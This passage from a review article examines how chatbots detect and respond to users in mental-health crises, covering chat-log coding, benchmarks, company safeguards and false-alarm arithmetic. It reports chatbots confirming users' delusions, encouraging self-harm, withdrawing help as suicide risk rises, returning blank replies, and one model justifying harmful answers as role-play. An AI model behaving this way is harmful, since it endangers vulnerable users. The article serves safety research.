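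The researchers drew up 28 codes for message content. Some apply to the chatbot, such as claiming to be sentient, and others to the user, such as expressing suicidal thoughts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each message matched each code, given the three messages before it. To check the scores, people rated 560 messages, 20 for each code, with three raters per message. The model's agreement with the majority of raters was moderate (a kappa of 0.566), and agreement among the raters themselves was slightly higher, at 0.613.

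These averages hide large differences between the codes. The four codes most useful for recognising a user in trouble came out as follows:

| What the user's message expresses | Flagged messages that raters confirmed | Kappa | Users with at least five flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 16 of 19 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 3 of 19 |
| A mental health diagnosis | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 15 of 19 |
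| Delusional thinking | 8 of 12 | 0.40 | 18 of 19 |

The exact figures could easily change with so few messages per code. But it makes sense that a model would recognise plain statements of loneliness or suicidal intent more easily than delusions, because to call a belief delusional, a reader has to know something about the world and decide whether the writer means it. This favours safeguards that respond to stated distress over ones that try to diagnose psychosis from a transcript.

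Because the subject is so serious, two of the researchers also checked all 81 messages that the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts, and confirmed 69. They did not check the unflagged messages in the same way, and they warn that people might use many different euphemisms for suicide, so the number of missed messages is unknown.

Most of these users said repeatedly that they felt alone, but on average the model flagged isolation in only 1.6% of a user's messages, or about one in 60. A short exchange would usually show no sign of it. Mentions of a diagnosis were about as rare, at 1.4%. They included people's own guesses, such as "I think I have ADHD", so they do not establish that 15 of the 19 had a diagnosed illness. They do suggest that a company wanting to apply group-based protection could often learn about a diagnosis from conversations without asking. But it would have to keep and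 search many private messages, and in this small test four in ten of the mentions it found would have been wrong.

It is hard to tell from the logs whether a crisis came first, because none of the 28 codes covers a lost job, a break-up or a lack of sleep. The researchers also left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so there is no comparison with unharmed users. Many lonely people presumably tell a chatbot that they are lonely and come to no harm. The researchers say the codes describe what happened to these 19 users and cannot distinguish delusional conversations from others.

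### Fiction and other people's troubles

People also write about crises that are not their own. The instructions for the 28 codes exclude fiction, jokes, song lyrics and other people's problems, and the researchers revised them several times to help the model separate role-play from sincere statements. Sharma and colleagues had the same difficulty with one group of moderately vulnerable users, who wrote long role-plays about suicidal or abused characters. These users controlled the story, and it was usually unclear whether the themes had any personal meaning for them.

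Safeguards should not ignore fiction altogether. Two users in that group briefly revealed real distress or said they were using the role-play to work through trauma. One of the 19 people in the chat-log study began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. A safeguard that was turned off during story writing would have missed the start of that case.

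A user who asks what to say to a suicidal flatmate needs a helpful answer, and treating that user as suicidal would be wrong and insulting. But some people ask about a "friend" because they are embarrassed to ask about themselves, and their messages may be worded identically. The chatbot might do best to answer the question while leaving room for the user to say more.

### Language around life events

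People do not always say what has happened to them, so researchers have also looked for changes in the ordinary words they use. Biester, Pennebaker and Mihalcea (2022), in *Emotional and cognitive changes surrounding online depression identity claims*, studied more than 5,000 users of the discussion site Reddit who had publicly said they were diagnosed with depression. Before the statement, these users wrote more about anxiety and sadness than matched users did, and the gap grew over time. They also used more words to do with thinking things through. Afterwards the differences shrank, and the users wrote "I" and "me" less often. Earlier research had linked frequent use of those words to depression.

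So changes in wording can begin before a person says anything explicit, which may help detect a crisis early. They can also fade while the diagnosis remains, so language may reflect a person's current state better than a diagnosis does. But these are averages over thousands of people. An average rise in sad words could come from large changes in a few users, and it doesn't show that software could identify the right individuals. Publicly disclosing depression is also different from losing a job or a partner.

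Stressful life events may be easy to recognise when people mention them, but such mentions may be rare. *Inspecting Vulnerability to Depression From Social Media Affect* used a survey and posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media site. Of the 77 people who reported a stressful life event in the survey, only about 10% had mentioned it in a post. People may well tell a chatbot more than they post publicly, since nobody they know is reading. Even so, a safeguard that relies on users mentioning an event such as redundancy will miss those who never do.

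How much people disclose can also change over time. In conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, Sharma and colleagues found that signs of vulnerability became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable or more comfortable talking about their troubles, or whether different people were giving ratings. A company that counted flagged crises would have the same problem deciding whether its product was doing more harm.

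Loneliness is hard to separate from depression by wording alone. *Head versus heart* compared the two in 3.4 million Facebook posts by 2,986 people. Both were associated with words about sickness, pain and negative feelings, although lonely people wrote more about thinking, and less lonely people mentioned friends and family and used "we" more often. Software that inferred isolation from a user's general vocabulary would probably flag many depressed people who have close friends. Explicit statements such as "I have no one to talk to" are rarer but much clearer.

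### Which signals a safeguard could use

A safeguard could draw on several kinds of signal, which need different amounts of history and have different innocent explanations:

| Signal | What it might look like | History needed | What imitates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated suicidal thoughts | "I want to die" | One message and those around it | Fiction, lyrics, past feelings, worry about a friend |
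| Stated event | "I was laid off last week" | One conversation | Fiction, asking for a friend, an old event, a welcome change |
| Stated isolation | "I have no one to talk to" | One message, but repeats mean more | Fiction, a bad evening, living alone by choice |
| Sleep loss | Saying so, or typing through several nights | A few days of times, with the user's time zone | Night shifts, a new baby, travel |
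| Rising use | Far more hours than the user's own norm | Weeks or months | A deadline, a new hobby, using the chatbot at work |
| Narrowing topics | Recipes and emails give way to one subject | Weeks or months | A thesis, a novel, a lawsuit, using another app for everything else |

Statements of suicidal thoughts or isolation are the most feasible signals to detect, because detection requires little chat history and the model in the chat-log study recognised them fairly well. Suicidal thoughts justify a response even without other signals. Isolation is common and often harmless, so it does not justify a response on its own, but it could make other signals more worrying.

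Sleep loss deserves more attention than it gets in either study. It featured in several of the published cases of delusions, and a company already has the times of a user's messages. Those times are ambiguous on their own, because someone who types at three every morning may be a nurse on night shifts. The chatbot could mention the hour and ask why the user is awake. A nurse could answer in a few seconds, and a man who has been up until three every night since his partner left might say that he can't sleep.

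Rising use is easy to count but hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues instructed their model to judge dependency by what happens when the chatbot is unavailable, not by long conversations or frequent use. Someone who carries on as normal without it is not dependent, however much they use it. Conversations in the chat logs also did not grow steadily longer. For 12 of the 14 users who shared more than one conversation, the longest came in the first half of their history. A rule that waited for steadily longer conversations could easily have flagged these users too late.

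The signals that depend on a long history also fail for new users. The woman treated in San Francisco, for example, had no earlier pattern of use to compare her behaviour with.

### Following a conversation over time

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues, argues that a single check comes at the wrong time for harm that builds more slowly. The article mainly criticises how companies and researchers test chatbots. Most tests present a scripted exchange of one or a few turns and grade the last reply, though newer ones often use five turns. Harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, and Morrin and colleagues think the danger often accumulates without any one message that marks the change. They compare the usual approach to an alcohol programme that treats only people who already have jaundice.

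They want tests to cover the whole dialogue and record, turn by turn, when a belief hardens, whether anyone challenges it and what happens next. Researchers could then estimate how many turns usually pass before the first sign of danger, and check whether changing the chatbot's design delays it. Short tests would still be useful if researchers compared them with long, realistic conversations.

The Claude study gives this argument some support, but only for certain harms. In most of the groups where Claude might have distorted a user's view of reality, the problem grew during the conversation as users built on each confirmation they received. Conversations in which users handed over moral judgements or decisions were more often stable, with users returning to ask the same sort of question, such as what to text a partner. Tracking how a conversation changes should therefore help more with delusional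 spirals than with dependence, where how much users delegate may matter more than whether that amount changes.

Morrin and colleagues suggest that the same methods could guide a chatbot's behaviour while someone is using it, for example by prompting it to mention human support earlier. This would suit crisis-based protection well, because a trajectory can show that a person is doing worse than they were last month, which a fixed threshold cannot. A trajectory is also the only way to tell when a crisis has passed and the extra protection should end. A rating of a single conversation, like those in the Claude study, can't show when that happens.

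Morrin and colleagues also make clear that text can reveal only so much about a person's state, however much of it a company reads. Two people can write nearly the same thing while one is calm and the other is highly agitated. Psychiatrists know that some of their highest-risk patients say the least, and that some whose speech is hard to follow are no danger to anyone. Morrin and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider evidence against their belief, and how strong their urge to continue is. Researchers would then find out how those people slept. With consent, they could also link donated transcripts to health records to see which patterns come before a hospital admission.

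The article is a proposal and does not test whether following users over time would identify more of those who come to harm. Following users would also require companies to keep more data. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to look back over a year. Deleting transcripts protects people who have confided in a chatbot, but it also removes the record of how they have changed. A company could reduce this conflict by storing a few measures, such as hours of use and time of day, and discarding the text. Those measures would show that the man was using the chatbot late at night, but not why he was awake.

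## What chatbots do once distress is visible

Detecting a crisis helps the user only if the chatbot then gives a better answer or the company brings in someone who can help. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. About 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. These figures come from OpenAI's own classifiers, as *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out. They therefore include some people flagged by mistake and omit anyone who never put their distress into words.

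### Helplines, other models and trusted contacts

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model at about the same time. More than 170 mental health experts helped it teach the model to recognise distress, calm a conversation down and guide people towards professional care. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the changes cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of test replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose most for prompts related to psychosis, from 27% to 92%, and rose from 77% to 91% for suicide. The two sets of figures must measure different things, since going from 27% to 92% would cut failures by 89%.

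OpenAI had also begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The company said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

Another measure involves someone the user already knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes an optional feature in which a user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people at OpenAI then reviews the case. mHealthSpot's *ChatGPT introduces Trusted Contact feature to alert loved ones about self-harm discussions* reports that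 OpenAI aims to complete this review within an hour and accepts that a notification may not always reflect what is happening. OpenAI already notifies parents when a teenager's account shows signs of distress.

Trusted Contact works much like the digital advance statements that Augustin and colleagues mention. It could help someone like Sophie Rottenberg, whose family learned only after her death that she had been confiding in ChatGPT. But a user determined to hide suicidal thoughts from their family may never switch it on.

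Chatbots differ in how they respond to talk of suicide or self-harm. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compared company policies as of February 2026 for Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies. Anthropic's classifier displayed a banner with crisis resources in Claude when it detected talk of suicide or self-harm. Google's Gemini gave crisis resources and ended the exchange when its filter rated a message as very likely to concern self-harm. ChatGPT kept talking and might offer a grounding exercise, which directs a person's attention to what they can see, hear and touch.

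Ending the exchange is hard to defend clinically, though it is easy to defend legally. A safety plan is a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, and Saltz and Leibowicz explain that giving someone a helpline number does not amount to one. Clinicians also use a "warm handoff", connecting a patient directly to the next source of care. Some people avoid helplines because they fear the police or being kept in hospital against their will. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly with human support.

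Most of these measures start when a user talks about suicide or self-harm, and OpenAI's model switching starts when a user shows acute distress. Mentioning a lost job or a break-up doesn't trigger any of them. The man who talks to a chatbot until three every night would probably get no extra protection from any of these companies until he said something much more alarming than that he was out of work. The companies have built crisis-based protection for severe distress, along with age limits for minors and some measures that apply to all users, such as Anthropic's automated checks for sycophancy.

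### Recognition without enough action

The tests suggest that chatbots now find it easier to recognise distress than to respond with practical help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of the conversations, and revised and extended a model's draft criteria for a good reply to each one. A panel of three language models then judged the replies. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion for practical help, such as naming the right crisis service.

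That figure sounds worse than it is. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete responses and found that in 94.5% of cases the model had offered some route to human help, although in a few it had done so only earlier in the conversation. If the sample is typical, the models offered no route in about 2% of the conversations where they had recognised the crisis. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME, appears to describe the same research, but "often give incomplete help" would summarise these results more fairly.

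Models did best on criteria about what to avoid and worst on those about actively helping. The median model met 98.2% of the criteria on not moralising and 94.5% on avoiding harmful content, but only 70.3% on practical resources and 46.0% on de-escalation (calming the situation). Rein and colleagues describe some replies as "unobjectionable and inert".

Rein and colleagues also showed models their own reply next to one that met a criterion they had missed. The models could nearly always pick the reply that met the criterion when they were shown it, but usually picked their own when they were not. This pattern accounted for 85% of the marks the models had lost. The models therefore seem able to tell what the clinicians wanted, but do not rate it as the better answer. Rein and colleagues leave open whether the clinicians or the models have the better standard. The scoring also favours long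 answers, which a frightened person may not read. The top model's typical reply ran to 747 words, against 320 for the median model, and a simple adjustment for length moves the top model from first place to seventh.

### Distress mixed with delusion

In some models, the gap between recognizing distress and acting on it becomes much wider when the user is also deluded. Aquilina and colleagues ran 4,200 simulated conversations with six models, using 30 invented users. Each user's 16-turn conversation had two versions, one with distress alone and one with an added delusion, such as a belief that the chatbot was sentient. The distress rose in stages until the last four turns, when the user talked about self-harm, suicide or hurting someone else. Another model checked whether each reply had directed the user to professional or other support.

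When Aquilina and colleagues asked the models to assess the user's distress, delusions made little difference. The models recognised moderate distress in 94% to 100% of final turns without a delusion and 88% to 99% of those with one. But OLMo-3-7B, a small model that anyone can download, directed users to support in 37.2% of final turns without a delusion and only 8.3% of those with one. The paper's summary emphasises this 4.5-fold fall, which comes from that model alone. Two other small or medium-sized models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B, also did considerably worse when there was a delusion. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Llama-3.3-70B intervened more often when there was one.

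So the failure depends on the model, and someone using ChatGPT or Claude would be less likely to encounter it than someone using an app built on a small downloadable model. Llama-3.3-70B directed more deluded users to support, but it also confirmed the delusion in 41% of turns. The three weaker models confirmed it in 53% to 61% of turns, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in fewer than 5%.

Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the problem builds up as a model accepts one premise after another. In the conversations with delusions, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises went with fewer attempts to get the user help (a correlation of -0.44). In conversations without delusions, the correlation was slightly positive. Sympathy for the user's feelings didn't account for the difference, because it had much the same association with intervention in both groups. This explanation is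 still a hypothesis. If it is correct, a safeguard that waits for talk of self-harm could act too late, because the chatbot may already have agreed for a dozen turns that the user has a divine mission.

### Companion apps

People in distress also use companion chatbots such as Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, and Replika, which offers a single long-term companion. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested both alongside four general-purpose chatbots between May and July 2026. They used the public versions, so their results include the effects of any safeguards the companies had added to the underlying models. A language model played six users, from teenagers to an elderly widow, in two versions each, one thinking about suicide and the other planning it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then checked the 960 conversations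 for nine harmful chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a harmful belief or taking the place of professional care.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
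| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The therapist character did worst, although it might be the most sensible choice for a person in distress. Grok recognised the crisis in 85.0% of its conversations but gave repeated harmful replies in nearly as many. Across the four general chatbots, better recognition was weakly correlated with fewer harmful responses (-0.165). The companion apps often gave sympathetic replies but rarely referred anyone to crisis help.

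Six experts checked the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but Liao and colleagues don't report comparing GPT-5.4's ratings of the conversations with human ratings. GPT-5.4 might also rate GPT-5.5 more favourably because both come from the same company. This bias could affect the order of the two best chatbots but is unlikely to explain a gap between 10% and 92.5%.

### Responses that do not match the danger

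Ideally a chatbot would do more as the danger rises, but not all do. In Liao and colleagues' test, the share of GPT-5.5 conversations with repeated harmful behaviour fell from 23.3% to 10.0% when the user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. The Character.AI characters fully recognised the crisis in 62% to 88% of conversations at the earlier stage, but in only 17% to 28% at the later one. Rein and colleagues found that average response quality was almost the same for users who were planning to harm themselves and users who were already doing so.

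A poorly aimed safeguard can bother people who are fine and leave the people in most danger with less help. One model in DistressBench had a filter that returned a blank reply in 34.2% of the conversations where the user grew more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A benchmark that counts refusals as safe would have scored every blank reply as safe. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, had a similar problem. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* describes a study in which crisis alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases but were missing from certain higher-risk ones.

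A chatbot can also keep replying but offer less help. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* reports that an OLMo model withdrew as more risk factors came up. The study covered one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders for mentioning seven risk factors, and the participants were therapists. It is a small study, but it describes a danger specific to safeguards that change with the user's state, which is that the chatbot becomes less helpful when the person finally says how bad things are.

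### Who the user is and what the user wants

None of these tests directly compares a person's condition with what that person is asking for. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) varied both. It combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, including having a belief confirmed, getting permission for something risky and becoming dependent on the chatbot. A language model instructed to draw out unsafe replies played each of the 30 resulting users three times with each of nine chatbots. Another model rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

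On average, users with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies, and users with obsessive-compulsive disorder received the least concerning. The riskiest aims were glorifying an extreme state of mind, relying emotionally on the chatbot and seeking help with a risky plan. But the effect of an aim depended on the user's condition. Chatbots generally did well with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, unless those users wanted a dependent relationship or help with something risky. Depressed users who romanticised their suffering received more replies that could encourage self-harm than other depressed users did.

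Vulnerability had a larger average effect than aim, but that doesn't necessarily support group-based protection, because the simulated users were acting out symptoms as well as having a diagnosis. The manic ones, for example, were sleeping little and full of urgent plans. None of them resembled the woman whose schizophrenia is under control. The results are better evidence of what happens when someone with active symptoms makes a particular kind of request. Neither a list of diagnoses nor a list of recent misfortunes would capture that combination of symptoms and request.

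Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six aims, and the chatbots' replies to them were significantly less concerning. The chatbots may have behaved better with these users, or the rater may have judged similar replies more leniently. Both could be true, since enthusiasm about a business idea is usually harmless but can be dangerous for someone who has not slept for three days. Their main argument is similar, that ordinary supportive behaviour becomes harmful when it reinforces the mechanism of a particular illness. Reassurance can help most anxious people but keep a compulsion going in someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

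The chatbots in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest score possible. Anthropic's models played both the user and the rater, but Claude still scored a low 1.9 when OpenAI's GPT-5 took over those roles.

Age made even less difference in DistressBench. Models scored 70.7% in conversations with users under 18 and 71.0% with adults. These scores offer some reassurance that chatbots don't treat minors worse, but they don't show that the replies suited minors. The criteria for practical help were not specific to minors, so a model could score well without, for example, suggesting that a 14-year-old talk to a parent.

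### Long conversations

Simulated users may also be easier to handle than real ones. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 of the 19 people in the earlier chat-log study. It gave newer models a user's message and the messages before it, then scored the new reply for 16 behaviours.

Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, appeared in 86.2% of the original replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. That difference overstates the improvement because Moore and colleagues had picked passages where the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when they ran it again on the same passages, its rate was only 50.3%. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer measure of the improvement, and it is still large.

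The main tests used histories of up to 20 messages. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Since the longest log in that study is hundreds of times longer, the tests probably understate the problem for the heaviest users. The tests also leave out the memory features that carry information between conversations.

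These results cast some doubt on switching to a reasoning model as a safeguard. Extra reasoning reduced GPT-5.4's delusional replies by 2.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. One of Alibaba's Qwen models often justified harmful answers in its reasoning as fiction or role-play. OpenAI's reasoning models may still follow the company's crisis guidelines more closely, but following those guidelines is a different task from refusing to join in a delusion.

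Other tests suggest that chatbots are becoming less likely to encourage harm outright but still fail in subtler ways. Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with things like farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the Seattle company Mpathic found a similar pattern in tests of six models, which had more trouble when the risk emerged gradually.

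### The case for universal protection

Improving the chatbot may matter more than sorting users if the same simulated person fares well with one chatbot and badly with another. Judging from Weilnhammer and colleagues' published statistics, the choice of chatbot accounted for nearly twice as much of the variation in concerning behaviour as the user's vulnerability did, and about six times as much as the user's aim. Liao and colleagues' six users met repeated harmful behaviour in most conversations with the companion apps but in relatively few with Claude Sonnet 5. A company could prevent much of this harm by improving its chatbot, without knowing which users were ill or had recently lost a job.

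Universal protection can also start earlier. If accepting false premises makes a chatbot less likely to help later, that tendency is best corrected before anyone is in crisis. Weilnhammer and colleagues tried something similar by rewriting the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation and letting the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies were less concerning for at least the next five turns, but only by an average of about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. Avoiding flattery in every reply might have a larger total effect.

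Sycophancy is also a problem for people who have no illness and will never trigger a crisis alert. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that sycophantic AI promotes dependence and weakens people's intentions to act for the good of others. Aquilina and colleagues cite research that found that training models to sound warmer makes them more likely to endorse false beliefs, which can affect any user.

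The prompting experiments in *Lost in Delusion* come closest to directly comparing safeguards that apply to everyone with safeguards that depend on the user's state. Aquilina and colleagues gave the four downloadable models extra instructions. A fixed safety instruction, the same in every conversation, raised the odds of directing the user to support by 71%. This was nearly as much as the 88% increase from telling the model to assess the user's distress before each reply. Assessing distress also reduced harmful replies, but not when the user was deluded.

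### Why some responses must depend on the user

The same experiment also provides the best reply to this argument. Models confirmed delusions significantly less often when they checked for delusional beliefs and then wrote themselves advice on how to respond, so the useful information was about the user's current state. Neither the fixed instruction nor the distress assessment made a significant difference. However, the method depends on an accurate check. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly detected delusions in 62% of the turns that had none, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the real ones.

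Treating everyone as though they might be in crisis also has drawbacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the safest models in that study, but it was more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5, which was about equally safe. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that more empathy, on the other hand, might reduce open encouragement of harm but make users more dependent. Some responses also make no sense as defaults. A person planning a birthday dinner doesn't need a helpline number, and a chatbot should ask whether someone is in immediate danger only when it has reason to think so.

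Chatbots can do much of this without anyone flagging the user, and the protection is then still universal. GPT-5.5 gave safer replies to people who were planning suicide than to people who were thinking about it, presumably based on the conversation alone.

Crisis-based protection in the stricter sense is needed for responses that outlast the conversation or involve other people. A chatbot with no record of last night's talk of suicide can't take it into account tonight, and a trusted contact can't help unless someone decides to alert them. Mistakes also matter most in these responses. An unnecessary message to a user's mother could frighten her badly and lead the user to say less next time, while an unnecessary helpline number is a small annoyance.

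## False alarms in suicide prediction and chatbot monitoring

The share of a safeguard's flags that are false alarms depends on how rare crises are as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose a company checks 300,000 conversations, and 1,000 of them come from users in severe crisis, about the rate that Sharma and colleagues found for Claude. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 900 of the 1,000. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 299,000 conversations, or 2,990. Only 900 of its 3,890 flags are then correct, a positive predictive value of 23%. At 95% specificity, that value drops to 6%.

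| Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 900 | 14,950 | 6% |
| 96.7% | 97.8% | 967 | 6,578 | 13% |
| 90% | 99% | 900 | 2,990 | 23% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 900 | 299 | 75% |

The second row uses the accuracy of a real system. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes a filter that looks for eight kinds of crisis in text conversations. Its positive predictive value for suicide was 87.5% on a test set in which about one in seven items was a true case. If only one in 300 items were a true case, about seven in eight of the same filter's suicide flags would be false alarms.

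The last row is plausible. If OpenAI's classifiers flagged 0.15% of weekly users for possible suicidal planning, they wrongly flagged at most about 0.15% of the users who were not suicidal, so their specificity per user was at least about 99.8%. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many suicidal users the classifiers missed.

Missed cases are hard to count because they are rare. In the first example, there are 100 missed conversations among about 296,000 unflagged ones, so a clinician would have to read roughly 3,000 on average to find one. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot called Ash, had clinicians check samples and applied the "rule of three". By this rule, if clinicians find no missed cases in *n* sessions, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. If they read 3,000 unflagged conversations and found no missed cases, the true rate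 could still be close to one in 1,000, about three times the rate in the example.

### Being in crisis and being harmed

In these calculations, a flag is correct if the user is in crisis, whether or not the chatbot will harm them. Most people in crisis probably come to no harm from a chatbot. Suppose a service has one million users and its chatbot will harm 100 of them. Suppose also that 20,000 users are in crisis, including 60 of those 100, and that 200,000 have a psychiatric diagnosis, including 33 of those 100.

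| Users who get extra protection | Number | Harmed users among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis | 200,000 | 33 | 1 in 6,061 |
| Anyone in crisis | 20,000 | 60 | 1 in 333 |

On these numbers, crisis-based protection reaches more of the people who will be harmed than diagnosis-based protection does, while affecting a tenth as many users. Even so, only 1 in 333 flags would precede harm from the chatbot, although many of the other flagged users might still welcome some help.

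The comparison depends heavily on these inputs, all of which are invented. The 33 is close to the pooled share of Human Line accounts that reported a diagnosis, which is probably too low. If it were 55, roughly the share in first-hand accounts, the rate for diagnosis would be about 1 in 3,600. The rate would be better still for a narrower group. If 10,000 users had a psychotic disorder and 8 of the 100 harmed users were among them, the rate would be 1 in 1,250, but a safeguard for that group would miss the other 92 harmed users.

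The figures for crisis are at least as uncertain. The calculation assumes the company can identify every user in crisis and nobody else. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the company would flag about 27,800 users, and about one in 500 flags would precede harm.

To replace the invented numbers, researchers would need to take a random sample of users, ask them about diagnoses and recent events, and follow them for a year or so to see who comes to harm. This would be the chatbot equivalent of Barker's study of workshop guests. Linking volunteers' transcripts to their health records, as Morrin and colleagues propose, would provide some of this data. An audit like *Beyond Simulations* can measure how well a detector recognises suicidal talk, but not what happens to users afterwards.

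### Suicide prediction from health records

Researchers have tried for decades to predict which patients will harm themselves. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Most of the algorithms used health records, not conversations. In the studies that followed patients over time, the algorithms had a specificity of 93% to 95%. Their sensitivity was about 45%, so they classed as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. Of the people they classed as high risk, 6% died by suicide in studies of suicide, and 17% harmed themselves in studies of self-harm.

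Individual studies can have a much higher positive predictive value because of how researchers chose the sample. One Turkish study compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. The patients made up 45% of its 218 subjects, and its positive predictive value was 83.5%. A South Korean study of 111,843 people from the general population, of whom about 0.1% died by suicide, had a positive predictive value of 0.3%. The Turkish algorithm was somewhat more accurate, but with the same sensitivity and specificity, its positive predictive value in the Korean population would have been only about 0.6%.

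Prediction is harder over shorter periods because the base rate is lower. About 6.5% of people leaving a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks. A company deciding whether to contact someone's family tonight must predict over an even shorter period, with a lower base rate still.

These studies also suggest that the invented example is too optimistic. In one that Spittal and colleagues cite, an algorithm had access to medical records, and the 5% of patients it scored highest accounted for 48% of suicides and 43% of suicide attempts over 90 days. A chatbot company probably couldn't find 60% of future harm among 2% of its users from their messages alone.

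Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than the older questionnaires. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias. The researchers recommend that everyone treated in hospital for self-harm should have their needs assessed and receive proven aftercare, whatever their score. This amounts to crisis-based protection that doesn't depend on prediction, because the hospital visit triggers the care.

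Recognising that someone is saying they want to die is easier for a chatbot detector than forecasting who will be harmed. The results on suicide prediction are therefore evidence against using a detector to make such forecasts, but much weaker evidence against responding to what a user has just written.

### Facebook's scanning and the police

Facebook has more experience acting on such signals at scale than any chatbot company. In 2017, after several people live-streamed their suicides, it began scanning posts and videos for signs of suicidal intent. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) describes an early version that produced too many false positives to help the staff who reviewed its flags. It could not distinguish a genuine threat from "I have so much homework I want to kill myself".

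The engineers improved the software by training it on posts that other users had reported and reviewers had judged harmless. These posts resembled real threats much more than ordinary posts did, so the software had to learn finer distinctions. It also used the time of posting and friends' comments. "Tell me where you are" tended to appear under more serious posts than "I'm here for you". A chatbot conversation has no such comments, so a company that monitors one lacks that signal.

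Reviewers could send the user a helpline number or, if the danger seemed imminent, contact the local emergency services. By November 2018 the software had led reviewers to contact emergency services 3,500 times in a year, or about ten times a day, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). Facebook would not reveal how many of these were real emergencies. It may not have known, because the company, citing privacy, told The New York Times that it didn't follow up on what happened after it alerted officers (*In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role*, 2018).

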